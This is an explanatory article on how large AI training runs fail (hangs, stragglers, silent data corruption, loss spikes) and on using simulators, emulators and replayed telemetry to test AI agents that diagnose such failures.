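# Testing AI agents on large training-run failures with simulated clusters, replayed telemetry and injected faults

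## How large training runs fail and what diagnosing them involves

Large AI models are trained on clusters of thousands of accelerators, mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), which do the arithmetic in parallel. Because all of them work on one model, one bad chip, cable or line of code can stop the whole job, slow it, or spoil what the model learns without an obvious error. Finding the cause is specialist work, and during 2026 several companies reported handing part of it to AI agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and query databases. It is hard to test how well an agent does this, because the failures occur on clusters that few people can spare for a test. Testers can instead use a stand-in, which is any cheaper substitute for a real large cluster. It can be a software simulator, a run in which software replaces most of the machines, the recorded logs and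 metrics of a past incident, or a fault that the testers cause on purpose. A stand-in is useful only if it keeps what makes the real problem hard, which is mostly the way the accelerators depend on one another.

### Thousands of accelerators in step

A training job runs many copies of one program. Each copy, called a rank, is a numbered worker process that usually drives one accelerator. In each training step, the ranks run a batch of data forward through the model and measure the error of its predictions (the loss). They then work backward to compute gradients, which give the direction in which each parameter should change, and update the parameters.

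To do this together, the ranks must exchange numbers through collectives, which are operations that every rank in a group, called a process group, must join. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, a March 2026 post about debugging jobs in the training library PyTorch, uses the example of all-reduce, in which each rank contributes an array of numbers and receives the sum of all the arrays. On NVIDIA hardware, a library called NCCL carries out these operations.

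Engineers divide the work in three main ways. In its simplest form, data parallelism puts a copy of the model on each GPU and combines the copies' gradients at the end of every step (Narayanan, *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters*). Tensor parallelism splits each layer across accelerators, usually those inside a single machine, where the links are fastest (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*). Pipeline parallelism gives successive blocks of layers to different ranks, which pass intermediate results forward and gradients back. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. They add expert parallelism, which places the sub-networks on different ranks.

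Real jobs combine these forms of parallelism. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) lists the published layout of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which uses 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, for a total of 16,384 GPUs (8 × 16 × 128). Each GPU belongs to a tensor group of 8, a pipeline of 16 and a data-parallel group of 128, and has to do its part on time in all three.

A collective cannot finish until every member has contributed. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect of one slow rank on an all-gather, a collective that gives every rank a copy of every other rank's data. Four ranks pass their data round a ring, and rank 0 sends slowly. Rank 1 waits for rank 0 in the next round, rank 2 waits for rank 1 in the round after, and all four finish late together. The delay then spreads beyond the ring, because its members also belong to other groups whose collectives come next.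 Deng and colleagues found that such anomalies can spread across a cluster within a few hundred milliseconds.

If a rank never arrives, the others wait. Synchronous training therefore needs every GPU to be healthy at the same time, which is hard to achieve with 100,000 GPUs. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) expect a failure every 18 minutes at that scale.

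### Four classes of failure

After a fail-stop fault, a component stops working altogether. The fault is easy to diagnose when an error identifies the failed component, as when the program that launched the ranks detects a process exit or a device monitor reports a broken GPU. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that locating such explicit failures takes 2 to 15 minutes. Diagnosis is harder when the fault produces only a hang. Deng and colleagues describe a job in which one GPU became defective and all ranks froze in network communication almost at once. No machine logged an exception, and a timeout ended the job ten minutes later. Engineers reproduced the problem only after running GPT-2 training on several machines for more than six hours.

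A straggler is a rank or machine that still works, but slowly enough to delay the others. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU training run, calls this a fail-slow fault and reports that operators noticed slow machines only by comparing speeds between sessions. Every rank's step takes longer, but the change can be hard to notice. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation at Tencent of a job on about 4,000 GPUs, where rank 3760 needed a median of 173 milliseconds for a backward computation that its peers finished in about 92. The whole forward and backward pass still took about 11,178 milliseconds on both the slow rank and the peers used for comparison, because a final gradient synchronisation made the ranks wait for each other. Three automatic detectors raised no alert, and an engineer found the slow rank by reading per-rank timings.

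Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. It may cause a NaN ("not a number", the product of invalid arithmetic), a jump in the loss, or no visible symptom. Ma and colleagues trained models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for this fault. The pretraining loss stayed close to that of a healthy machine while the parameters drifted away from their correct values. Tracing such a fault to a machine is slow. On a job of about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions with numerical causes to seven machines, after investigations that took from several hours to several days. One investigation began with 32 consecutive parameters, out of two trillion, that had suddenly become enormous.

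A loss spike is a sudden rise in the training loss, which may or may not recover. It is strictly a symptom, but it deserves its own class because it is often the only evidence an investigator has at the start. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) list model design, training procedure, data quality and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) as sources of instability, and add hardware faults as an underexplored source. When they flipped bits in a GPU's forward-pass calculations, some of the resulting spikes were small, vanished immediately and looked just like ordinary training behaviour.

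A training run can also be faulty without a loss spike. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon's system for checking training runs, reports a loading bug that transposed weight matrices in the model gpt-oss-20b. The loss began at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell as usual, and the run passed its stability checks.

### Why the symptom appears far from the cause

If one rank's gradient is corrupted, the all-reduce that synchronises gradients adds it to thousands of good ones. Every rank then holds the same wrong sum, which doesn't show which rank the corrupted gradient came from.

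Collective timings can be misleading because a slow GPU arrives last at each collective and so spends the least time waiting in it. The other GPUs wait longer, so someone looking for slow communication would suspect them instead. Salpekar and colleagues therefore look for unusually *short* collective times to find the GPU that delays a job.

Zhou and colleagues describe a case where this confusion led an operations team to a wrong diagnosis. The step time of a job on about 10,000 GPUs rose from 30 seconds to over 90. A separate monitoring system reported a server port down on one of the affected machines, and the operators scheduled a network repair. Traces from individual ranks showed that eight of them took about 5.7 times as long as the group average on a calculation that involves no communication. Replacing the affected machines restored the speed. An agent given only the alarm would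 also have had good reason to blame the network.

A single symptom can also have different kinds of causes. Among a month of incidents in ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced 21 hangs to infrastructure and 5 to user code. They traced illegal memory accesses more often to user code (41) than to infrastructure (21).

### Watchdog timeouts and the Flight Recorder

NCCL has no built-in check for misuse, so if the ranks of a process group call different collectives, or the same one with incompatible arguments, the operation waits forever. All ranks in the group must issue matching collectives in the same order. Formally, if $C_i^p$ is the $i$-th collective that rank $p$ issues in the group, then $C_i^p$ and $C_i^q$ must match for every $i$ and every pair of ranks $p$ and $q$.

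To prevent endless waiting, PyTorch runs a watchdog thread that polls each collective and raises an error, the NCCL watchdog timeout, if one has not finished within a set time (ten minutes by default). The error message gives little more than the stuck collective's type, size and sequence number. According to PyTorch, the first rank to report the timeout is rarely the one that caused it, and the collective in the message may not be the cause either. In Meta's fleet, almost all these timeouts come from ranks that have fallen out of step, so a longer time limit does not help. More than 60% start on the CPU side, for example when a rank gets stuck loading data or takes a different path through the code. Another 20 to 30% come from network or hardware problems.

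PyTorch's Flight Recorder helps diagnose collectives that time out. It keeps a buffer on each rank that records recent collectives. Each record includes the collective's type, the size and data type of its arrays, the call stack (the chain of functions that led to the call), a sequence number within the process group, and whether the collective is missing, scheduled by the CPU, started on the GPU or complete. After a timeout, every rank writes its buffer to storage, and the fr_trace tool lines up the records and lists the mismatches. The list shows which ranks differ and how, but the reader still has to work out why.

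### A hang at collective 812

*Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts* (Liu, Wu and Thakore, June 2026) describes work at Meta and shows how an agent can do the rest of the diagnosis. Its example is a generic scenario modelled on frequent incidents, not a single logged job.

A job fails during the backward pass with a watchdog timeout that mentions an all-reduce. The agent first groups the ranks by the last progress each one made. Most are waiting at collective 812, a few are still at 811, and one shows no recent collective at all. That rank's CPU call stack places it in a different phase of the step.

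Either something has stalled the odd rank's CPU, so it never schedules the next collective, or the rank has followed a different path through the program. These problems need different fixes. In the scenario, the evidence favours the second explanation, that the rank has returned early from the step.

Next the agent checks earlier operations, since collective 812, the one named in the error message, is only where the job got stuck. All ranks agree through step *t*. In step *t* + 1 the odd rank never reaches gradient synchronisation, and the sequences diverge from there. The earliest mismatch is therefore at the boundary between the two steps, before collective 812.

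Once it has that location, the agent reads the source code of the function that runs a step, looking for a condition that can evaluate differently on different ranks. The common causes Liu and colleagues list are an early-stopping rule that only one rank evaluates, a skip that depends on the contents of a batch, and an exception handler that catches an error locally and continues. The agent should state precisely that this rank returns early because condition X is true, and that X can differ between ranks because it depends on local data.

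Finally, it proposes a probe, a check that could confirm or rule out the explanation. This might be a step counter on each rank, a log line just before each collective with a fingerprint of the array's metadata, or an assertion that the early-exit decision is the same on every rank. Putting the assertion at the branch turns an intermittent timeout into an immediate failure at that decision. The fix is then to make the decision jointly, for instance by stopping all ranks whenever one stops.

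Training runs at Meta have hung because ranks got out of step with one another. In one incident that PyTorch describes, faulty conditional logic made some ranks skip a metrics calculation, depending on their data, while the rest waited for them. In another, GPUs were stuck in what looked like two variants of the same collective. Engineers first asked why the variants differed, which was the wrong question. The call stacks showed that they were two consecutive operations. Badly configured input sizes had let some ranks leave the first operation early.

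### What a test of diagnosis must supply

A test that asks for the same work as the 812 hang has to give the agent five things.

1. Evidence from many ranks. The log of a rank at 812 shows an all-reduce that never finished. The diagnosis begins only when the agent can compare that rank with the others.
2. The source code, in the version that ran. Telemetry (the logs, metrics and event records of a running system) can show where ranks parted, but the condition that parted them is in the program.
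3. Freedom to choose probes. A stalled CPU and an early exit look alike until someone thinks to inspect the odd rank's call stack. If the test hands over that stack unasked, it has done part of the diagnosis itself.
4. A way to confirm a cause, such as the assertion at the branch or a rerun with one thing changed. Otherwise an agent has no means of telling a correct explanation from a merely plausible one.
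5. A known answer. Salpekar and colleagues could report that their own non-agent tool found the offending server in 97.8% of hangs because they had injected the roughly 1,500 failures themselves.

A test also has to set how detailed the known answer should be. ByteDance's system deliberately removes a group of suspect machines so that training can resume quickly. After one hang it evicted six machines, and several days of stress testing showed that two of them had defective GPU cores. Naming all six would be enough for an operator who wants to restart the job, but it would be a poor answer in a test of whether an agent can find the cause.

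### Agents already doing this work

What is known about agents on real clusters comes from the companies that run them, and they have mostly published successes.

*Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026) presents five cases from AMD. The agent follows written runbooks, reads logs and source code, and queries a database of metrics, but it cannot submit or cancel jobs. In one case, a 192-GPU job had lost 23% of its speed. The agent matched each drop to network retransmissions on particular machines and named four to exclude. In a new run without them, throughput recovered from 2,520 to 3,287 tokens per GPU per second. In another case, a coordinator had declared two tasks dead, but the agent found that their GPUs had drawn full power throughout the 15 minutes in question and concluded that the alarm was false. A third job slowed down although every system metric was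 normal, and the agent attributed the slowdown to the model's expert routing reorganising itself.

The evidence for these conclusions varies in strength. A rerun supports the network diagnosis, but the routing diagnosis rests on two curves that changed at the same step. Huang and Gu say that several cases needed repeated analysis and correction, that simultaneous faults can mislead the agent, and that people should verify any high-impact recommendation.

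Amazon gives the fullest count of diagnosis results. Wen and colleagues report that 50 of its agent's 61 diagnoses reached the responsible code. The agent picks the test that needs the fewest resources among those that could reject its current hypothesis, and a human reviewer approves its plans and confirms each problem. One diagnosis concerned a run on eight machines that had tried to allocate hundreds of gigabytes of memory in a single request. A check on one machine reproduced the error in about three minutes. The code contained an operation whose memory use grew with the square of the text length, and the resulting formula matched all 16 logged requests exactly. Amazon's jobs were small for the field, however, with recommended configurations of at most 16 machines with eight GPUs each.

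Other companies offer less evidence for their claims. Zhou and colleagues say that in preliminary experience at Tencent, agents cut average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to minutes. Meta reports "strong early results" in the abstract of a talk at the @Scale conference but gives no figures. None of the four companies reports how often its agent named the wrong cause.

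## Simulating a training cluster in software

A simulator uses a model of a training job to predict how the job will behave, without running the training code. It needs few GPUs or none, because one ordinary server can represent a job on thousands of them. Engineers wrote these programs to compare hardware and settings before paying for real runs, so their main output is how long one training step will take. An agent diagnosing a problem works in the opposite direction, starting with a step that took too long and having to find the reason.

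### From settings to a step time

Simulators differ considerably in their internal design. To compare them, *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the work into five stages. The user first describes the model, the hardware and the training settings, including the degree of each kind of parallelism. The simulator then does the following.

1. It divides the model according to the parallelism settings. With 8-way tensor and 4-way pipeline parallelism, for example, this gives 32 pieces.
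2. It assigns the pieces to devices and records which devices form a group. This settles which messages stay inside a machine and which cross the network between machines.
3. It builds a graph of the step. The nodes are computations and communications, and the edges show which of them must finish before others can start. Some simulators keep only coarse phases, such as forward and backward, which is faster but can miss overlap and waiting.
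4. It gives every node a duration.
5. It plays the graph through in time, letting operations overlap where the hardware would allow it. The moment when the last device finishes is the predicted step time.

A tester can introduce a slow device or link at the fourth stage by giving its operations longer durations. The fifth stage then passes the delay to other ranks through the dependencies, as happens on a real cluster. How accurately the simulation reproduces this spread depends on what the graph contains and where the durations come from.

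### Where the durations come from

The quickest way to estimate how long an operation takes is with a formula. *Charon* (2026), which describes a simulator from ByteDance, uses the roofline model for computations. This model calculates the time needed for arithmetic and for memory traffic, then takes the longer of the two. It does reasonably well for simple operations, but its average error was 31.84% on FlashAttention-3, a heavily optimised attention routine. Charon can also run an operation on a real GPU and store the measured time, or estimate times for unfamiliar sizes with a small statistical model trained on the stored times. The statistical model's average error on FlashAttention-3 was 2.22%.

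Alibaba's simulator, *SimAI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), also relies on measured computation times, but it models communication in much more detail. It runs a real training framework on a single machine as if it were part of a full cluster, skipping all the actual communication, to get the list of operations that the job would issue. It then uses parts of NCCL's own code to break each collective into sends and receives between pairs of GPUs, and simulates the individual packets as they cross the network.

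ASTRA-sim, an open-source simulator, lets the user choose how much network detail to model. Its simple network model calculates each message's transfer time as a fixed delay plus the message size divided by the bandwidth, while an alternative passes the traffic to the packet-level simulator ns-3. Earlier versions treated a write to a remote GPU as one network transfer. A real GPU repeatedly loads a small piece of data, often 128 bytes, and sends it to the other GPU to store, with synchronisation along the way. *ASTRA-sim 3.0* (Won, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) adds these loads and stores to the model. The change is mainly intended for inference, where messages are small and fixed delays matter more than bandwidth.

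Simulating a network packet by packet is slow. Wang and colleagues say that simulating one GPT-3 training step on 128 GPUs with earlier tools could take a day, while the real hardware takes two seconds. In *ATLAHS*, Shen, Jordan and colleagues (2025) recorded real training jobs on a Swiss supercomputer and replayed the communication through two network models, one that treats each message as a whole and one that follows packets. For a job on 32 machines, the message-level model took about four minutes and the packet-level model took 85 minutes.

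On a network with ample capacity, the two models' predictions for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model agreed within 1%. Shen and colleagues then simulated a network in which the machines under each switch could send four times as much data as the switch's uplinks could carry, and the predictions differed by more than 120%. The crowded uplinks were dropping packets, but the message-level model does not include uplinks, so it still simulated transfers at full speed. For the same reason, a tester could not use it to simulate an uplink fault.

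### One slow link in a ring of 1,024

A formula is still enough to show why a slow link is hard to find. In a ring all-reduce, each rank cuts its array into as many chunks as there are ranks. At every step it sends one chunk to the next rank and receives one from the previous rank. The first half of the steps adds the chunks up, and the second half carries the finished sums round to everyone. The usual estimate of the time is

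$$T = 2(p-1)\,a + 2\,\frac{p-1}{p}\cdot\frac{n}{B}$$

where $T$ is the time for the whole all-reduce, $p$ is the number of ranks, $a$ is the fixed delay of each step, $n$ is the size of the array on each rank, and $B$ is the bandwidth of each link. There are $2(p-1)$ steps, and each one moves a chunk of size $n/p$ over every link.

With 1,024 ranks, a 1 GB array, 50 GB/s links and a delay of 5 microseconds per step, the all-reduce takes about 50 milliseconds. Its 2,046 steps add up to 10.2 milliseconds of fixed delay and 40.0 milliseconds of data transfer.

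If one of the 1,024 links drops to 5 GB/s, a chunk of slightly under 1 MB takes about 195 microseconds to cross it instead of 20. The link still has to carry 2,046 chunks, one after another. As in the four-rank ring that Deng and colleagues describe, each rank has to wait for the one before it, so the whole ring runs at the speed of the slow link. With $B$ set to 5 GB/s, the data term grows to 400 milliseconds and the total to about 410. All 1,024 ranks take roughly eight times as long as usual to finish.

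The formula doesn't depend on where the slow link is, so the step time is 410 milliseconds for any of the 1,024 possible positions. Other faults can produce the same total, such as an increase in the fixed delay to 181 microseconds per step with every link at full bandwidth, or one slow GPU joining a healthy all-reduce 360 milliseconds late.

An agent can distinguish some of these explanations by repeating the all-reduce with an array of only 1 MB. The formula predicts 10.6 milliseconds for the slow link and 370 milliseconds for the longer delay. The agent can then identify the kind of fault, but it still has to find the link.

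### How accurate the predictions are

Engineers have to infer the delay $a$ because they can't read it off a data sheet, and the estimate is sensitive to the value they infer. In *CALIPER*, Lahmer, Seibel and colleagues (2026) fitted a simulator to a German supercomputer and arrived at 18.3 microseconds for each send between machines. Using that value instead of 5 in the example above raises the healthy estimate from 50 milliseconds to 77.

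Such fitting greatly reduced the simulator's error in their study. With hand-chosen parameter values, the average error for collectives among four GPUs in one machine ranged from 23.5% to 39.0%, depending on the collective. Lahmer and colleagues then kept known properties such as link speeds fixed and fitted only the uncertain parameters, using 389 all-reduce measurements. On message sizes and collectives left out of the fitting, the average error fell to about 1%. A second round of fitting, on 64 GPUs, gave errors of 1.3% to 4.8% for all-reduce on 8 to 64 GPUs.

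They used 64 GPUs for the second round because a small group cannot separate a one-off start-up cost from a delay that recurs at every step. A ring of four has 6 steps and a ring of 64 has 126, so the recurring delay is much easier to see in the larger ring. They also warn that a good fit can conceal errors that cancel out. For instance, if the simulated job does less in parallel than the real one, the fitting procedure can compensate by assuming a faster network, so the total looks right even though the network speed and the amount of parallel work are both wrong.

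A simulator can predict total step time accurately while making large errors in its parts, as Dong and colleagues found when they compared two simulators on a 1.8-billion-parameter model running on one machine with eight accelerators. Calculon uses formulas, while vTrain uses measured durations, which in this test came from ten other parallelism layouts. On six layouts that both could handle, the average error in step time was 8.88% for Calculon and 1.86% for vTrain, and both identified the fastest layout. On the same model, however, vTrain's error was 136% for exposed communication, which is communication time that does not overlap with computation. On the symmetric scale they use, a single error of that size means a prediction about five times too large or too small.

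If a simulator divides time wrongly between communication and computation, the error may not matter to an engineer who only wants the fastest layout. It would be a serious flaw in a diagnosis test, because one of the first things an agent has to decide is which of the two accounts for the lost time. The simulator's output would mislead the agent even before anyone had introduced a fault.

Errors can also grow when a simulator is used on a model it was not built for. In a test by Dong and colleagues with a 32-billion-parameter model on several machines, Calculon predicted 73.8 seconds per step, but the real step took 112.2 seconds. Calculon did not support that model's form of attention, so they had to substitute another.

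The reported figures for SimAI are much further apart. Wang and colleagues report an average deviation of 1.9% from real results. They built their benchmark suite around GPT-3 and LLaMA, whose variants made up more than 94% of the language models in their six-month sample of jobs. Both are dense models, in which every token passes through the same layers. Xi, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale*, tested SimAI on mixture-of-experts models and report an average error of 77.2%.

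Xi and colleagues offer two explanations. SimAI's description of the job omits the work of choosing experts and moving tokens to and from them. It also fails to capture how pipeline stages differ and wait for one another, so it misses idle time. Of the five stages, the error is in the graph, and more accurate durations would not make up for the missing nodes.

Both figures can be correct, because each describes SimAI on a particular kind of workload. There is also some reason for caution about the larger figure, because Xi and colleagues were comparing SimAI with PrismLLM, their own system for running real training code on a few GPUs. The result of such a comparison depends partly on how much work goes into adapting the competing system. The Charon team fixed minor bugs in the competing simulators and recalibrated them before its own comparison.

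The most accurate simulations at large scale come from companies that can keep measuring their own clusters. Charon's error stayed under 3.74% on training jobs with up to nearly 10,000 GPUs. *Enabling AI Network Cross-Layer Design and Operations with Arcadia* (Wang, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's simulator has average errors under 5% when it models individual packets and under 10% when it treats each transfer as a steady flow. Meta recalibrates it continuously against production data because firmware, libraries and hardware change from day to day. A tester without access to such a cluster should expect larger errors.

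### Modelling slow links and slow devices

Most simulators assume a healthy cluster, but *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) can also simulate faulty network links. Each link has its own queue, so a chunk of data arriving at a busy link has to wait. To simulate a degraded link, RAPID-LLM reduces the link's bandwidth or raises its delay. It removes a failed link from the network and reroutes the traffic, which can overload other links.

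The test simulated a 70-billion-parameter Llama job on 96 GPUs and placed one fault at a time on each link in the busiest part of the network, under six parallelism layouts. A link that lost 75% of its bandwidth slowed the job by up to 34.8% on average, depending on the layout, while a link that failed completely slowed it by at most 9.1%. The degraded link did more harm because traffic continued to use it, whereas the simulator rerouted traffic around the dead one. An agent that expects the most broken part to cause the worst slowdown would therefore look for the wrong fault.

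In RAPID-LLM's simulations, a 25% loss of bandwidth increased step time by at most 1.8%, far less than the simulator's average error of 10.0% across 124 comparisons with published measurements. A tester can still compare simulations with and without the fault, since both share the same errors. But an agent could not detect so mild a fault by comparing a real step time with a simulated one. The published measurements are also ordinary performance benchmarks, so they don't directly test the simulator's predictions for a damaged link.

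Faults also make simulation slower. The layers of a language model are nearly identical, and so are many groups of GPUs, so RAPID-LLM normally simulates one of each and reuses the result. In one set of tests, this cut the number of network events by a factor of 129 to 145, and Karfakis and colleagues say they need this reduction for jobs above 1,000 GPUs. A faulty link breaks the symmetry, so RAPID-LLM can't use the shortcut. Simulating faults therefore takes the most computation on large clusters, where diagnosis is also hardest.

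According to *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (Kumar, Temura and colleagues, 2025), the leading training simulators assume all devices and network connections are alike. To recreate the slow rank that Tencent's engineers found, a tester would need a simulator that accepts separate durations for each rank.

Those durations have to come from a real incident. A simulator can calculate how a slow GPU affects the rest of the job, but it cannot predict how much overheating will slow a GPU. Xi and colleagues consider thermal throttling too complex to model accurately. In their own cluster, one overheated GPU lengthened every step of a job from 5.63 to 6.38 seconds.

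### What an agent could and could not see

A simulator would give an agent timings, including at least the step time. A more detailed simulator can show when each operation started and ended on each rank, and Charon can export these timings in the style of the PyTorch profiler, which engineers use on real jobs. Packet-level models add queue lengths and dropped packets, and some simulators also predict memory use. These outputs are enough for a realistic straggler problem, in which the agent must compare ranks to find the one slowing down the others.

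An agent working with such a simulator would not see error messages, stack traces or driver events (records that a GPU's driver writes when the hardware reports a problem), because the software that produces them is not running. Arcadia goes further than most simulators by simulating hardware failures and sending the affected job back to its last checkpoint, but its output is still a time estimate.

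Software faults are missing for the same reason. The hang at collective 812 occurred because one rank evaluated a condition in the training code differently. A simulator normally starts from a graph in which all ranks issue matching collectives, and it has no training code where the agent could find that condition. It also doesn't calculate gradients or loss, so it cannot produce silent data corruption or a loss spike.

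To turn a simulation into a diagnosis task, the tester has to make up the evidence the simulator does not produce, starting with random variation. Charon does not model network jitter or other chance effects, so ranks with the same work would get identical times and a slow rank would be obvious. The tester should add fluctuations similar in size to those in real runs, preferably taken from measurements.

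The tester must then write the logs, alarms and hardware counters the task needs, and make them consistent with the simulated timings. If the counters show retransmissions on one machine while the simulated queue builds up at another, the task has two defensible answers. Some of the invented evidence should also point to the wrong cause, like the network alarm that misled Tencent's operators. All of it will reflect the tester's idea of what a fault looks like, which may be tidier than a real fault.

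The simulator can calculate the results of probes that measure time, so the tester doesn't have to make them up. Suppose the slow link in the ring of 1,024 ranks is one rank's connection to the network. The agent could split the ranks into two groups of 512 and time a 1 GB all-reduce in each. By the formula, the all-reduce would take 45 milliseconds in the healthy group and 404 in the other. After nine rounds of halving the slow group this way, two suspects remain, and the agent can find out which is faulty by testing one of them with a healthy rank. The tester can score the agent on both its answer and the number of probes it needed.

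## Running real training code with most of the cluster faked

Unlike a simulator, an emulator runs the real training code and replaces only part of the cluster with software. The agent gets real exceptions and call stacks, and it can attach a debugger. How much it can learn about the missing ranks depends on how the emulator handles collective calls.

A collective affects a rank through its structure (its type, process group, array shapes and position in the sequence), its timing, and the values it leaves in memory. An emulator can preserve each of these separately, so a tester has to know which ones it preserves. Mismatched collectives are a structural fault, a straggler is a timing fault, and a NaN is a fault in the values.

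### PyTorch's fake process group

The simplest emulator is the fake process group that comes with PyTorch. In version 2.6, it needs only a rank number and a group size (*FakeProcessGroup.hpp*). A tester can start a single process as rank 37 of 1,024, and the training program will set up the process groups and arrays that rank 37 would have in a real job of that size.

Every collective then returns immediately without communicating. On a real cluster, the wait function pauses the program until the operation has finished. In the fake group, it ignores its time limit and immediately returns success.

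The fake all-reduce leaves the array unchanged. If four ranks hold 3, 5, 1 and 7, a real all-reduce leaves the sum, 16, on each, but the fake one leaves the first rank with its own 3. A fake receive also leaves its buffer unchanged, so a pipeline stage computes with whatever the buffer already held. The main form of the fake all-gather copies the rank's own array into every slot. According to a comment in the source, some of PyTorch's setup code gathers an array from all ranks to check that they agree, and the copies let that check pass. PyTorch's *fake_pg.py*, which registers the fake group, contains a warning that every collective will produce wrong results.

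When most of the cluster is faked, the arrays keep their shapes, and the program issues its collectives in the usual order as long as no branch depends on a number from another rank. The values no longer match those of a real run, and neither does the timing, because a step lasts only as long as the rank's own work.

Collectives in the fake group always complete, so no rank would wait at collective 812 and there would be no watchdog timeout to investigate. The probe suggested for that case asserts that all ranks made the same early-exit decision. If it used all-gather, it would compare the rank's decision with copies of that decision and always pass, even if ranks in a real run would disagree.

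An agent could still use the fake group to look for the cause. It could run the ranks one at a time, each with its own data, log the collectives they issue and compare the lists. A rank that returns early would have a shorter list than its peers. This works only if the condition for returning early depends on something the process has locally, such as its rank number or its batch of data.

Real training systems use the same trick when the values don't matter. *LiveR* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds GPUs to a job while it runs. New workers start with mock process groups, whose collectives return locally, so they can build the model and compile GPU code without holding up the other workers. They discard the mock groups before joining the training.

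### Real code on every rank, simulated GPUs

A hang needs at least two ranks. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) present *Phantora* as a way to estimate performance. It runs the training framework's real code for every rank but replaces NCCL and CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. Phantora times each computation on a single real GPU for given array shapes, calculates communication times with a network simulator, and moves each rank's virtual clock forward by these amounts.

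The ranks run as ordinary processes, so the network simulator has no advance list of their transfers. Suppose rank 0 starts a transfer and the simulator calculates when it will finish. Rank 1 may then issue a transfer that begins before that finish time and uses the same link. The simulator goes back to when the second transfer began, shares the bandwidth between the two, and corrects every later time that depended on the first transfer.

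This correction is valid only if an operation's duration never changes what the program does next. It usually doesn't, but a watchdog timeout is an exception. A simulated collective starts only when every rank in the group has called it, so a rank that skips one should leave its peers waiting, with a real call stack on each process for the agent to inspect. A tester would have to check separately that the timeout fires as it would on a cluster.

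The tester describes the network in a configuration file, including the bandwidth of each switch port, and can slow a port by lowering its bandwidth there. An earlier version of the work, *Phantora* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), notes that the network simulator leaves out congestion control and assumes that each transfer reaches its fair share of bandwidth immediately, so the simulation would not show a fault in congestion control.

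Phantora's biggest limitation is that the values in GPU memory are meaningless, so it can't be used to test an agent on silent data corruption or a loss spike. Users of the training framework Megatron also have to turn off gradient clipping, which limits the size of updates, because it takes the square root of a number copied from GPU memory. That number is effectively random and may be negative. The 2025 version doesn't support mixture-of-experts models either, because the amount of data each rank sends depends on the computed routing.

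The junk values do save memory, because they let processes on one server share a single copy of the model's parameters. With sharing, the 2025 version fitted 64 simulated GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model into 44.5 GB. A server with 256 GB of memory could hold only nine without it.

Phantora reproduces memory errors well. It tracks the GPU memory that the program requests and returns CUDA's own error when a request exceeds the capacity the tester has set. In the 2025 tests, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ran out of memory at a batch size of 4, both on a real GPU and in Phantora. An agent could investigate such a failure using the real code and error message.

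Qin and colleagues checked Phantora's accuracy against published training speeds on up to 128 GPUs and found an average error of 2.9% and a maximum of 8.5%. Xi and colleagues compared Phantora with their own PrismLLM on 32 GPUs and found that Phantora's error was 12% in typical cases and up to 64% with short text sequences. Short sequences give the GPU less to do, so the time the CPU spends running Python becomes a larger part of the step. Xi and colleagues say that Phantora leaves this time out by default. The 2026 version can either count each process's CPU time or ignore it, so the gap between the two evaluations may partly reflect this setting. A diagnosis test should include CPU time, since most of the watchdog timeouts in Meta's fleet start on the CPU side.

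### RankLens: one real rank and a recording of the others

*A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, October 2026) introduced RankLens, which keeps one rank and replaces the rest with records. Engineers first run the real job with recording switched on. They can then run one rank's original program on a single GPU, and it does all its own computation. RankLens intercepts each collective and looks for the matching record by process group, type, size, order and position in the training step.

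It has three modes, which restore progressively more of what the missing ranks contributed.

- Structure replay uses the recorded list of communications. It shows whether the program still issues the expected operations in the expected groups.
- Structure and timing replay adds a duration for each operation, so an engineer can study step time and waiting. The call itself returns immediately and the operation completes later, which lets the rank compute in the meantime as it would in the real job.
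- Value-enhanced replay also puts the recorded results into memory. The rank then continues with the numbers that it received in the original run, including any faulty ones.

Wang and colleagues tested RankLens against real jobs on 8 to 64 GPUs, using the training frameworks DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM. To compare structure, they gave each communication call a signature $\sigma$, made up of its type, number of elements, data type and size in bytes. They then counted how often each signature occurred and calculated

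$$\text{match} = \frac{\sum_{\sigma} \min\big(N_{\text{real}}(\sigma),\, N_{\text{replay}}(\sigma)\big)}{\sum_{\sigma} \max\big(N_{\text{real}}(\sigma),\, N_{\text{replay}}(\sigma)\big)}$$

where $N_{\text{real}}(\sigma)$ and $N_{\text{replay}}(\sigma)$ are the counts in the real job and in the replay. For calls that carried training data, the match was 100% in every configuration. With small control messages included, the lowest figure was 93.61%.

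The formula compares counts but not order, so a replay that issued the same collectives in a different sequence would still score 100%. Two ranks that issued collectives in different orders could hang a real cluster, so a tester using RankLens for hangs should also compare the sequences.

When RankLens used recorded durations, its error in step time was at most 4.46%. The same run supplied both the durations and the true step time, so this figure measures how well RankLens reproduces a run it has already recorded. When RankLens estimated missing durations from similar operations in past records, the error was at most 4.84%. Recording durations slowed the real jobs by less than 4%. Recording the values as well added more overhead, so Wang and colleagues record them only for selected investigations.

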